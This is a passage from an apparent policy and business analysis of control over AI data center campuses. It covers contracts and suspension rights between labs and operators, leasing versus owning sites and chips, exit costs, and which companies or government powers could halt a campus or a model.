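If such a clause exists, its effect depends on its wording. "Harms humanity" could mean a mass-casualty attack or a chatbot answer that Musk finds offensive, and the contract might let SpaceX, an arbitrator or a court decide what counts. Anthropic's lawyers would presumably have resisted letting SpaceX, a competitor, decide alone.

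Musk's remarks deserve more weight than a typical chief executive's, because few people at SpaceX could overrule him. According to the June prospectus, he was expected to hold about 82 percent of the votes after the share sale, and he chairs the board. His remarks are evidence of what SpaceX might want to do, but they can't create a contractual right that the agreements don't contain.

Musk's remarks also conflict. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that he has publicly attacked Anthropic's chatbot, while Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026) reports that he promised in July not to sabotage the company. Since then SpaceX has agreed to rent Anthropic far more capacity and to give up its right to exit for several months, which is better evidence of its intentions than either remark.

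### What a standard cloud contract allows

No suspension clause from an agreement between a large operator and a frontier lab is public here, but Oracle publishes the standard cloud services agreement that it offers to ordinary customers. Under that form, Oracle may suspend a customer if it *believes* that one of these has happened:

- something seriously threatens the security or availability of the service;
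- the customer, or someone using the service through it, is committing an illegal act;
- someone has broken the acceptable-use rules, which forbid, among other things, using the service to injure people or damage property.

Oracle should give advance notice of a suspension when that is practicable and lawful, and restore the service promptly once the problem is over. During the suspension, the customer can still access its data and must keep paying.

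An operator with these terms can act much faster than CoreWeave's landlord at Ellendale, which has to end the lease first. Under its standard form, Oracle need only believe that the customer has broken the rules before it acts. Oracle normally has to give the customer 30 days to correct a breach before ending the agreement permanently.

These terms fit an AI lab badly because a lab has so many users that some are certain to do something illegal. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that customers who violated its usage policy provided 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Anthropic's policy differs from an operator's, but Oracle's form, read literally, would almost always give the operator grounds to suspend a service that large.

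A lab with good lawyers would therefore negotiate terms, which might limit a suspension to the account or machines involved, require notice except in an emergency, and make the operator accept the lab's enforcement against abusive users. OpenAI very likely has such terms at Abilene, and Anthropic probably has them with SpaceX, but neither has published them.

### Amazon cut off Parler in about a day

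Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on Amazon Web Services (AWS). On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told Parler it would suspend the account late the next day. AWS had found posts that encouraged violence, and it didn't think Parler could remove such posts reliably.

Parler went offline and sued AWS, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to fix a breach. On 21 January, Judge Barbara Rothstein of the federal court in Seattle refused to order AWS to restore the service, because the contract also let AWS suspend a customer immediately, and Parler hadn't denied breaking the rules. She was deciding only whether Parler should get its service back while the case continued, but that decision matters most to a business that is offline.

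Parler returned in mid-February with a different host, after about five weeks. Rhodium did better, winning orders to restore its power at Rockdale. The contracts explain much of the difference. Whinstone's right to suspend service depended on an unpaid bill, while AWS had a much broader right and could cite many offending posts.

An AI lab would have more bargaining power than Parler but would find it harder to move. Parler needed ordinary web servers, which many companies rent out, but no company keeps 325,000 spare GPUs for a customer that suddenly loses its supplier.

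### What is known about Oracle and OpenAI

In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing from Oracle over about five years, starting in 2027. OpenAI had announced in July that it would develop up to 4.5 gigawatts of capacity with Oracle in addition to Abilene. So the $300 billion may not cover any of the eight buildings at Abilene, which may have a separate, older contract.

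The reported price gives a rough idea of what Abilene is worth to Oracle:

- $300 billion ÷ 5 years = $60 billion a year
- $60 billion ÷ 4.5 GW ≈ $13 billion per gigawatt a year
- 1.2 GW at Abilene × $13 billion ≈ $16 billion a year

This estimate assumes that OpenAI pays a similar price at Abilene and that both capacity figures measure the same thing. It could easily be off by several billion dollars.

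Neither company has published what OpenAI must pay, and it isn't known whether the contract is take-or-pay. But Oracle reported that the value of work its customers had contracted for but not yet received rose from $138 billion to $455 billion in the quarter that ended in August 2025. Accounting rules generally exclude later years of a contract from this figure if the customer can leave without a substantial penalty. If the OpenAI deal caused most of the increase, as press reports suggest, OpenAI probably doesn't have the option Anthropic will have to leave on 90 days' notice.

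The figure is weaker evidence about Oracle's own right to leave. Oracle might have kept the right to suspend OpenAI for non-payment, illegal use or a security threat, since nearly every cloud company does. Nothing public suggests that Oracle can take the Abilene chips back just because another customer offers more.

Oracle would have trouble if OpenAI left, because Oracle's own leases last much longer than five years. By the end of November 2025, it had signed $248 billion of leases that hadn't yet begun, nearly all for data centers and cloud capacity, with terms of 15 to 19 years. Its lease at Abilene reportedly runs for 15 years.

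Suppose OpenAI's contract at Abilene also lasts five years and OpenAI doesn't renew it. At the rent estimated earlier, about $1.0 billion to $1.5 billion a year, Oracle would still owe the joint venture $10 billion to $15 billion over the remaining ten years. It would also have eight buildings full of five-year-old chips. Oracle could look for another user or sublease the buildings, and it might well find someone because the site has so much power. But it would owe the joint venture the rent whether or not it did.

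An early default by OpenAI would be worse. In the second year, for example, Oracle would have far more money tied up in Abilene's chips than in the next few years' rent. That would give it a strong reason to suspend OpenAI's service and find another customer, but an equally strong reason to renegotiate first.

### What each side would lose

For Anthropic, SpaceX is an expensive supplier that would be hard to replace quickly. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure bill. It doesn't name the supplier, but the amount matches what Customer B paid SpaceX. SpaceX probably supplies less than half of Anthropic's computing, because Anthropic reports that short-term capacity costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its long contracts. The extra cost helped turn a second-quarter operating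 profit of $974 million into a $567 million loss in the third quarter, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

Ninety days is plenty of time to copy a model's weights to another site, but very little time to build a new site. SpaceX's record for bringing a first cluster online is 91 days, at Colossus II, and its prospectus gives about two years as the industry benchmark for a new 100-megawatt data center. Anthropic would have to fit the work into capacity it already had, or buy more from suppliers who knew its need was urgent. Customers would probably notice slower service or tighter usage limits, and Anthropic would have to delay some training runs.

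Anthropic has ordered plenty of long-term capacity, but some of it may arrive too late to help if SpaceX leaves. About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on compute can still be canceled or depends on conditions, such as a supplier raising money or finding a building. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of that $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027, months after SpaceX could have left.

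The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if compute became scarcer, SpaceX could end the agreements and offer new ones at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have almost no choice but to accept. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026) reports this argument and Musk's reply that the clause applies to both sides, so SpaceX would lose revenue if compute became plentiful and cheap.

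Palihapitiya is right that SpaceX could demand more from Anthropic, but he probably overstates how much. Doubling the fee would raise it to $6.2 billion a month, and tripling it would raise it to $9.3 billion. Anthropic's total revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month. Its revenue is growing fast, so it might be able to afford a higher price by the middle of 2027, but at close to its current size it couldn't pay one supplier double for long and stay in business. SpaceX could realistically demand a much smaller increase, or better terms on something else.

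SpaceX would also risk losing about $100 million in revenue, based on $3.1 billion a month, for every day the chips had no paying user. It had about 1.7 gigawatts of capacity at the end of September, and Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and roughly 10 more in 2027. If SpaceX builds even half of that, it will have less need of Anthropic's chips for Grok and more trouble finding other tenants. If politicians slow construction, existing chips become more valuable. Palihapitiya expects new Democratic governors to slow construction, and Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, campaigned for a pause on approving new data centers.

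Anthropic, rather than SpaceX, may end the agreements. It has told investors that it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX agreements first. Responding to November reports that Anthropic might stop renting after mid-2027, Musk said that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite to happen.

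Oracle and OpenAI depend on each other more heavily. At the end of November 2025, Oracle had $523 billion of contracted future revenue, so a $300 billion contract with OpenAI would make up more than half of it. Once full, the Abilene campus will provide computing capacity equal to about 60 percent of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. OpenAI has since added other suppliers and could move some of its customers' requests to them, but it would struggle to replace that many chips at once.

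SpaceX could immediately use at least some of Anthropic's chips, because it trains its own models. Oracle doesn't develop frontier models that compete with OpenAI's, so it would have to find another customer for nearly everything at Abilene while still paying rent on all eight buildings.

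## How much control does a customer gain by leasing or owning more of the campus?

An AI lab that worries about losing its supplier can take over some of the supplier's layers by leasing the chips itself, then leasing the building, and finally buying the land. Each step gives the lab more rights, but the number of companies it depends on falls slowly. The table shows how many companies could stop at least some of the machines by withdrawing. It excludes lenders, guarantors, fuel suppliers and governments.

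| Arrangement | Example | Companies that must cooperate | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity | OpenAI at Abilene | Oracle, Crusoe, the joint venture, Lancium, AEP Texas | 5 |
| Leased chips in a contractor's building | Anthropic at Lake Mariner, if it leases the chips there | Chip-leasing company, Fluidstack, TeraWulf, Somerset, the utility | 5 |
| Direct lease of the building | Anthropic in Kentucky | TeraWulf, the utility, a chip-leasing company, probably a contractor to run the servers | 3 or 4 |
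| Own buildings, other companies' power plant | Google in Wyoming | Tallgrass (land and turbines), an AEP subsidiary (fuel cells), Black Hills (utility) | 3 |
| Own site | OpenAI in Georgia, if it builds and runs everything | Georgia Power (utility) | 1 |

Leasing the chips doesn't shorten the list, because a chip-leasing company and a contractor replace the cloud company that did both jobs. The Georgia figure is a best case, since OpenAI hasn't settled who will finance or run that campus. The table leaves out chip makers because they can't easily take back chips they have sold, although every customer depends on them for the next generation.

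### Cloud capacity needs the least money

A cloud customer uses a campus that others pay to build. Anthropic has agreed to buy $45 billion of computing from Nscale, a British AI cloud company, at a site in West Virginia, according to TNW's *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain’s Nscale*. The full campus and its power plant will cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips. Nscale and its backers presumably have to raise most of the $71 billion before Anthropic's payments cover it.

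A customer can also leave easily early on. Microsoft signed a letter of intent for the same West Virginia site in March and withdrew during the summer. If it had bought the land, it would have needed to find a buyer before leaving.

The drawback is that the operator may be able to leave too, as SpaceX can from early 2027.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is gaining control of infrastructure almost entirely by committing to future lease payments. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier, according to Global Data Center Hub's reading of the October prospectus. The lease total covers many years of rent, but even if every lease ran for 20 years, the payments would average $16 billion a year, about 17 times Anthropic's rate of capital spending.

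Those leases start between 2026 and 2028, so Anthropic does not yet have most of that control. It depends on the developer to finish each building first.

The prospectus describes a newer approach called Anthropic Direct, in which the lab leases chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings that contractors run. Forlini reports that outside partners will secure the land, power and buildings, and that Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion before interest under the five-year leases, or about $25 billion a year.

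In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan with Fluidstack. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) describes the plan as Anthropic's first major build-out outside its cloud partners. The first Anthropic Direct facility opened in 2026, and the prospectus names a Fluidstack company as a provider of development and operations services.

As at Lake Mariner, Fluidstack leases the data center from a developer and, as far as Lockwood can tell, installs and operates the chips, network and storage.

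Leasing the chips should remove the risk that an operator ends the contract and gives them to another lab. Even if Fluidstack looked after the machines, it couldn't lawfully rent them to a rival while Anthropic held the lease. Leasing also gives competitors less information. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might learn about its business and computing needs by supplying the company.

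The contractor still has physical control. Its technicians can shut down a rack, and a dispute over its fees could affect the service. Normally a customer can threaten to replace the contractor, but that is harder when the contractor is also the tenant. At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack holds the building leases, so Anthropic couldn't simply dismiss it and keep the building.

Anthropic still needs money from its competitors. Forlini lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Google and Amazon would provide about 45 percent of the total for a strategy meant to reduce Anthropic's dependence on them. This is an improvement for Anthropic, because a company that has helped pay for chips can't redirect them to its own models as easily as a cloud operator can. But Google or Amazon could decline to finance the next batch of chips.

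### Twenty years of power for five-year chips

Anthropic's strategy, according to the prospectus, is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator [AI chip] investments". It orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, but some of its power and data center arrangements have initial terms of 20 years. Over that time, a building could house chips from four consecutive five-year leases.

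This order makes financial sense because the chips cost more than the building. Take a 400-megawatt campus, with building rent at the price of Hut 8's Texas lease and chips at Van Nieuwerburgh's cost:

- Building rent: 400 MW × $1.86 million ≈ $740 million a year, or $3.7 billion over five years
- Chips: 400 MW × $28 million ≈ $11.2 billion for each generation

Anthropic secures the scarce part, a powered site, by committing to the building first. It can then postpone about three-quarters of the spending and choose the chips later. Its software already runs on four chip families, so it can still fill its buildings if one chip maker fails to supply it.

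However, the building may not suit every future chip. AI racks already need far more cooling than older racks did, and a tenant that signed a 20-year lease in 2026 would still be paying for the same cooling plant in the 2040s. The tenant could refit the building, but that would cost money and take the machines offline for a while.

Long power contracts also transfer risk from the power company to the lab. Global Data Center Hub reports that Anthropic's contracts include annual price increases, take-or-pay payments and uncapped fuel charges. The fuel charges are probably the smaller risk. A gas plant the size of Abilene's would burn about 80 million cubic feet a day, so each extra dollar per thousand cubic feet would add roughly $29 million a year, while the chips the plant could power would cost around $10 billion. The take-or-pay payments would matter more if demand for AI fell.

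Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a data center provider's contract to buy power. This puts the lab in a position like Google's at Lake Mariner. The guarantee makes it less likely that the provider will lose its electricity over an unpaid bill. But if the provider fails, Anthropic could owe money for power that the provider agreed to buy.

Besides the leases, Anthropic's fixed or minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to about $265.6 billion in the first half of 2026, and agreements after June added about $245 billion in minimum obligations. The filing's measures overlap, so adding them to the leases would count some spending twice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic is bound by its commitments while its income comes from customers who can leave at any time.

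### Leasing the building directly

In Kentucky, Anthropic PBC will lease capacity directly from TeraWulf's subsidiary Raylan Data, without an intermediary. The 20-year lease covers about 401 megawatts at Hawesville, with delivery between late 2027 and early 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

If Fluidstack defaults at Lake Mariner, Google could take over the building, and Anthropic would probably have a right to stay for no more than 12 months. In Kentucky, Anthropic will have a tenant's right to stay as long as it pays its rent, and it could replace a contractor without losing the building.

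TeraWulf could still default on its own debts, so Anthropic would want non-disturbance agreements from any lenders with a claim on the site. Anthropic also depends on the utility and the chip supplier as much as before. It signed the lease itself, not through a subsidiary, so TeraWulf can probably pursue all of Anthropic's assets for unpaid rent. CoreWeave limited this exposure at Ellendale by signing some of its leases through project companies.

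In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a much larger direct lease, for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity at the PORTS-Pike campus in Ohio. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. OpenAI will start paying only as completed capacity becomes available, so SB Energy and its backers will bear the cost of delays.

A direct lease doesn't necessarily let the lab run the building or choose its chips. SB Energy will operate the Ohio site, which will host only Nvidia hardware. Nvidia is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and building shells for the first 4.25 gigawatts. OpenAI hasn't said how long the exclusivity lasts. If it covers the full 20 years, OpenAI will have to buy four generations of chips for the site from Nvidia. Anthropic's ability to switch between four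 chip families would be much less useful under such a lease.

### What OpenAI owns in Georgia

OpenAI has gone further in Effingham County, near Savannah, by buying the land. Its affiliate Octans GA LLC paid $773.6 million for about 1,440 acres in July 2026, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026). The county's development authority had first presented the price as about $350 million, roughly what the authority received. Another $406 million went to the private company behind the industrial park, or to others on its behalf.

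The land is for Project Camellia, a planned 3.2-gigawatt campus. OpenAI is designing and developing the campus and contracting with Georgia Power for electricity, which will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) lists the design, financing and operating model as unfinished. OpenAI owns the site, but there is no data center on it yet. It might either own the buildings or lease the land to a developer and rent the finished buildings back.

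OpenAI's budget suggests other companies will own much of the campus. Van Brimmer (2026), in *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center*, reports a $20 billion plan and an early proposal for four buildings. At Van Nieuwerburgh's costs, a 3.2-gigawatt campus would need about $42 billion for buildings and grid works and another $90 billion for computing equipment. OpenAI hasn't published a breakdown, but $20 billion would pay for less than a sixth of the total.

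Buying land is a cheap way to remove a landlord. OpenAI paid a high price for its land, more than half a million dollars an acre, but the total is only about 0.6 percent of that estimated $131 billion. Owning the land lets OpenAI avoid a risk that Oracle may face at Abilene, where someone else's default on the ground lease could threaten the buildings.

OpenAI may have to give up title to the land to get its tax break, however. The county has promised to halve OpenAI's property taxes for 15 years. For that to happen, the development authority would need to take back title, though not control, according to The Current's *Effingham promises homeowner tax breaks from part of OpenAI windfall* (2026). In deals like this, the company usually rents the property back and can recover the title at the end. OpenAI would then formally be a tenant, and its control would depend on the terms of its agreement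 with the authority.

OpenAI has a strong reason to accept. The Current's *Anatomy of a secret coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) reports that the authority's head expects OpenAI to pay about $870 million in tax over the 15 years. If that figure already includes the discount, the tax break is worth about another $870 million, which is more than OpenAI paid for the land.

Owning the site also won't end OpenAI's dependence on its utility. Georgia Power both delivers and sells electricity, so OpenAI will rely on one company for what two companies do in Texas. OpenAI has also promised to cut its demand during peak hours by up to 1 gigawatt, or 31 percent of the full 3.2 gigawatts. Software could make some of these cuts by slowing the chips or moving work to another campus, but without a backup supply, OpenAI would have less computing whenever it cut demand.

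The county can still prevent construction. It approved the site plan in November but postponed a vote on a data center moratorium until January, and the project needs further approvals, according to the Effingham Herald's *Effingham Approves OpenAI Site Plan, Tables Moratorium* (2026). The plaintiffs in one lawsuit are challenging the zoning itself, arguing that the county should have held a public hearing before it allowed data centers on industrial land without special conditions, The Current (2026) reports. OpenAI isn't a defendant, but it could lose the right to build there if the plaintiffs win.

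A tenant or cloud customer could go elsewhere if such trouble arose, as OpenAI did when it declined the Abilene expansion. To leave the Georgia site, it would have to sell 1,440 acres, probably for much less than it paid if the zoning had just failed.

### How Google displaced Crusoe in Wyoming

A customer can have a lot of control before it leases or owns anything. In July 2025 Crusoe announced a 1.8-gigawatt campus near Cheyenne, Wyoming, with Tallgrass, an energy infrastructure company backed by the investment firm Blackstone. Less than a year later Crusoe was no longer involved, and its prospective customer, Google, was in charge of the data center.

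The companies gave conflicting accounts of the change. Bloomberg's *Crusoe Touts 5 Gigawatts of Data Centers, Pauses Wyoming Site* (2026) reports that Crusoe said on 9 June 2026 it had paused work "at the request of our customer". The next day Black Hills, the local utility, said the project had not paused and was going ahead without Crusoe. Jean's *Partner Pulling Out Doesn’t Slow Huge 2.7GW Cheyenne Project Jade Data Center* (2026) reports that Tallgrass officials told a local newspaper Crusoe had left about two months earlier.

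Torrence, Lim and colleagues (2026), citing anonymous sources, report in *Crusoe Pushed Aside at Wyoming AI Project After Google Concerns* that Google had raised concerns about Crusoe's costs and timetable. Google declined to comment, but Crusoe confirmed that it had entered exclusive talks with a customer and never had a signed agreement. Crusoe therefore had no contract that obliged Google to stay.

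Google, meanwhile, was dealing directly with the companies that controlled the power. Measured AI traced these relationships through county, utility and federal records:

- Tallgrass had owned the land since December 2025 and was developing the gas turbines.
- A subsidiary of AEP had bought fuel cells for about $2.65 billion and agreed to sell their entire output to Google for 20 years.
- In April, Google agreed to advance refundable cash to Black Hills for generating equipment. It had paid $285 million by the end of June.

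All three companies could carry on without Crusoe but would have struggled to replace Google. Black Hills' chief executive said the utility had wanted from "day 1" to negotiate with the company that would use the power. Crusoe's main asset was a set of local approvals held by one of its subsidiaries.

On 30 June Google filed its own site plan, with four data center buildings instead of five. On 5 November *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce* (Walter, 2026) presented the campus as a $17 billion investment by Google. Crusoe announced the next day that Google had acquired its Wyoming site. Neither company has published the price. Tallgrass still owned the land in August, so Google may have bought only the approvals and the work that Crusoe had already done.

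Crusoe describes the sale as the completion of its early development work, and may have made a decent profit on it. It is also still building another campus for Google in Texas, so their relationship didn't end. But Crusoe had planned to build the Wyoming data center, and Google was able to take that job away.

Crusoe was in a much stronger position at Abilene, where it could offer the site to Microsoft once OpenAI declined it. In Wyoming, the landowner, the power developer and the utility had all attached themselves to the customer. Other developers may be in just as weak a position. Carson Kearl, an analyst at the energy data company Enverus, told Jean that most developers like Crusoe haven't named a customer, and that he thinks they don't have one. He expects 80 to 85 percent of planned projects to fail, largely because there won't be enough chips to fill them. A company that already has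 the chips and the money can therefore choose among many sites.

Google's influence over its remaining partners is weaker. According to Measured AI, it will own the data center buildings and a set of batteries but none of the power plant. Tallgrass owns the turbines, the pipeline that feeds them and the substation that all the power passes through. Black Hills will buy the electricity and resell it to Google. Google could replace Crusoe fairly easily because Crusoe had built almost nothing. Replacing Tallgrass would require another source of gas, another substation and, if Google hasn't bought the land since August, another site.

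### What it costs to leave

The arrangements differ most in what a lab would owe if it left early. The table estimates this for a lab that leaves a 400-megawatt campus after one year. It uses the rent and chip costs above and the estimated price of Oracle's deal with OpenAI, about $13 billion per gigawatt a year. The estimates exclude interest, electricity and the cost of running the site.

| Arrangement | Paid before the machines run | Still owed after leaving |
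|---|---|---|
| Cloud capacity with 90 days' notice | Little | $1.3 billion |
| Cloud capacity, take-or-pay for five years | Little | $21 billion |
| Leased chips in a contractor's building | Little | $9 billion for chips, plus anything promised to the contractor |
| Leased chips and a 20-year building lease | Little | $9 billion for chips and $14 billion in rent |
| Owned site and chips | $16 billion, plus land | Nothing, if the lab didn't borrow |

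These numbers are rough, but the gap between the two cloud contracts is too large for the assumptions to explain. A cloud contract is flexible only if it has a short notice period. A five-year take-or-pay contract commits nearly as much money as leasing the chips and the building, and it gives the lab no right to occupy any space.

A lab that leases or owns might also recover some of its loss by subletting the building, finding another user for the chips or selling the site. Google has a similar option for some of its Wyoming power supply. If the campus doesn't go ahead, AEP can make Google buy the fuel cells for roughly $2.9 billion, about 10 percent more than they cost, but Google may install them anywhere in the United States. A cloud customer can resell unused capacity only if its contract allows it.

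A lab would most likely want to leave a campus when demand for AI had fallen. Other labs would then be trying to sell their buildings and chips too, so the resale value would be lowest when the lab needed it. Anthropic can limit this risk by getting some of its computing under contracts that can be ended on short notice, as it does with SpaceX, but SpaceX may then end the contract first.

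## Whom can a government order to stop a campus?

A government that wants to stop an AI model would do best to order the lab, because only the lab can switch the model off everywhere. To shut down a building, it would order the companies that control the electricity. But no US federal statute appears to let an official simply tell an American lab to halt a training run or stop serving a model, so the government has to use a power that Congress wrote for something else, such as exports, pollution or war.

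In June 2026 the Commerce Department's use of export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two of its models. In November the department applied export controls to data centers that rent chips to Chinese companies.

### Who would receive the order

| Recipient | What it could stop | What it knows about the workload | Which government reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner (Lancium at Abilene) | A building or the whole campus, if it controls the substation | How much power each building draws | The one where the land is |
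| Building owner and building operator (the joint venture and Crusoe) | A data hall or a building | Power use and heat | The one where the building is, and the companies' home government |
| Operator (Oracle) | One customer's machines, or all of them | The customer's name, the number of chips and the hours of use, but usually not the content | The one where the servers are, and the operator's home government |
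| Lab (OpenAI) | One job, or one model at every site | Nearly everything | Its home government, and others where it does business |

The companies closest to the power supply know the least about the computing. If a government wanted to stop a training job that used 16,000 of the 50,000 chips in one Abilene building, Lancium could cut power to the building, but that would also stop the other 34,000 chips. Oracle could withdraw only the machines running the job if someone told it which they were. OpenAI could cancel the job in seconds without affecting anything else.

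If a government orders a lab to stop a training run, officials have to trust the lab, because they can't easily tell from outside whether it has canceled the run or restarted it under another name. They can much more easily check that a building has shut down, because it stops drawing power. But shutting one campus doesn't stop a model for long if the lab has a saved copy and enough chips elsewhere, so a government that distrusted a lab would probably have to send orders to several companies at once.

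The site and the main companies at Abilene are American, so there is little doubt which country's law applies. Abroad, one government may have authority over the site and another over the company that runs it.

### The letter that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for particular exports. Commerce fairly often sends such letters to American companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This letter barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models without a license. Fortune (2026) reports that the ban extended to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

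Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that an American company had warned officials about a way around the models' safety guardrails, which could give users powerful hacking capabilities. Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too.

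On 26 June, a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began returning the next day (Stanciuc 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Most customers had been without the models for nearly three weeks.

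Anthropic rents computing from Amazon, Google, SpaceX and others, but Commerce didn't need to send any of them an order. Nobody had to shut down any chips, and Anthropic could use the same machines for its other models. If Commerce had instead told one cloud company to stop serving Anthropic, the lab could have moved at least some of the work to another.

The letter restricted who could have access to the models, as Mayer Brown describes it, and didn't order a stop to computing. Anthropic could apparently have kept serving Americans if it had been able to tell them apart from everyone else, and its American staff could probably have continued training new models. A lab with better identity checks might lose only part of its service under a similar order.

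The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security;
- a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It had also concluded, in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or code behind it. And it had stretched a regulation about particular countries into a worldwide restriction. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce authority over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors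 didn't think Commerce already had it.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Congress has exempted decisions under the 2018 act from the usual law on judicial review, so a challenger must do more than argue that a decision was unreasonable. Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The court may never rule on that argument because Commerce has since lifted the controls.

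The legal doubts made little difference to users, because Anthropic obeyed within hours. A government can also influence a company without a formal order. On the day of the second letter, another AI developer limited the first release of its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request.

### A rule for data centers with Chinese customers

The November rule concerns chips instead of models. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in other countries' data centers. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using remote access to get around restrictions on chip shipments.

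BIS had a legal problem to solve. In 2009 it had concluded that renting out computing power isn't an export at all, and it had repeated that view in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule mostly avoids the problem by regulating the chip:

1. An advanced chip is subject to American export rules, wherever it is.
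2. A company exports it, transfers it within a country or puts it to a new use.
3. That company knows the chip will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
4. The company therefore needs a license.

The duty can also fall on a company that had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An operator that bought chips to serve European customers and later rented them to a Chinese customer could need a license for the change.

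"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That equals about 300 GB200s, or a little over four of Abilene's racks. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across several sites, because BIS adds up the computing at "linked" data centers that share work as one system.

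Data centers that were already providing this much computing to such companies when the rule took effect on 19 November 2026 have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. If they continue without one after that, they "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions are a serious threat to an operator that needs more chips, but they don't shut down the chips it already has.

Operators can realistically meet this duty because they know who their customers are and can usually find out where a parent company has its headquarters. They don't have to know what the customer is computing. The drawback is that the rule covers harmless workloads as well as dangerous ones. A Chinese company forecasting the weather on 1,000 H100s would need the same license as one training a frontier model.

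The rule should have little direct effect on Abilene, where the chips are in the United States and the end user is American. It also removed the export category for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025. Commerce's published rules now cover chips and data centers in much more detail than models, so another order like the one in June would probably have to come in a private letter. Just Security argues that without broader safety regulation, Commerce may have no other option.

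### Emergency powers, courts and permits

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives a president the broadest economic power of any law. After declaring an emergency, the president can block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has any interest. OpenAI has foreign investors, including SoftBank, so a president might argue that the law covers its property. The emergency must involve a threat that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, so an accident at an American lab would be a much weaker reason to use the law than a foreign government's theft of a model.

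The act also exempts "informational materials" and personal communications. In September 2020, a federal judge in Washington blocked the Trump administration's ban on new downloads of TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, partly because of those exemptions. An AI lab could make a similar argument about a chatbot's answers, but that argument would be harder to make about a training run.

Two older laws come closer to physical control. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defense contracts ahead of other work. The government could use it to push OpenAI's jobs off some of Oracle's chips, but only by giving those chips something else to run. The Communications Act allows the president to close "any facility or station for wire communication" during a war or the threat of one. Congress added that power during the Second World War. It isn't clear whether a data center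 counts as such a facility, but the fiber links that connect it to its customers might.

A president can't fill these gaps by decree without authority from Congress or the Constitution. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War because neither had authorized it.

Regulators and courts can stop a company that has broken the law from using an AI system. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years in a 2023 settlement. In 2021 the commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete models built from users' photos without proper consent. Both orders applied to the company that used the system, wherever its computers were.

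Texas's AI law took effect in January 2026. It lets the state's attorney general seek an injunction against a company that develops or deploys AI for certain prohibited purposes, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves. The company first gets 60 days to fix the violation, so the law is no use in an emergency.

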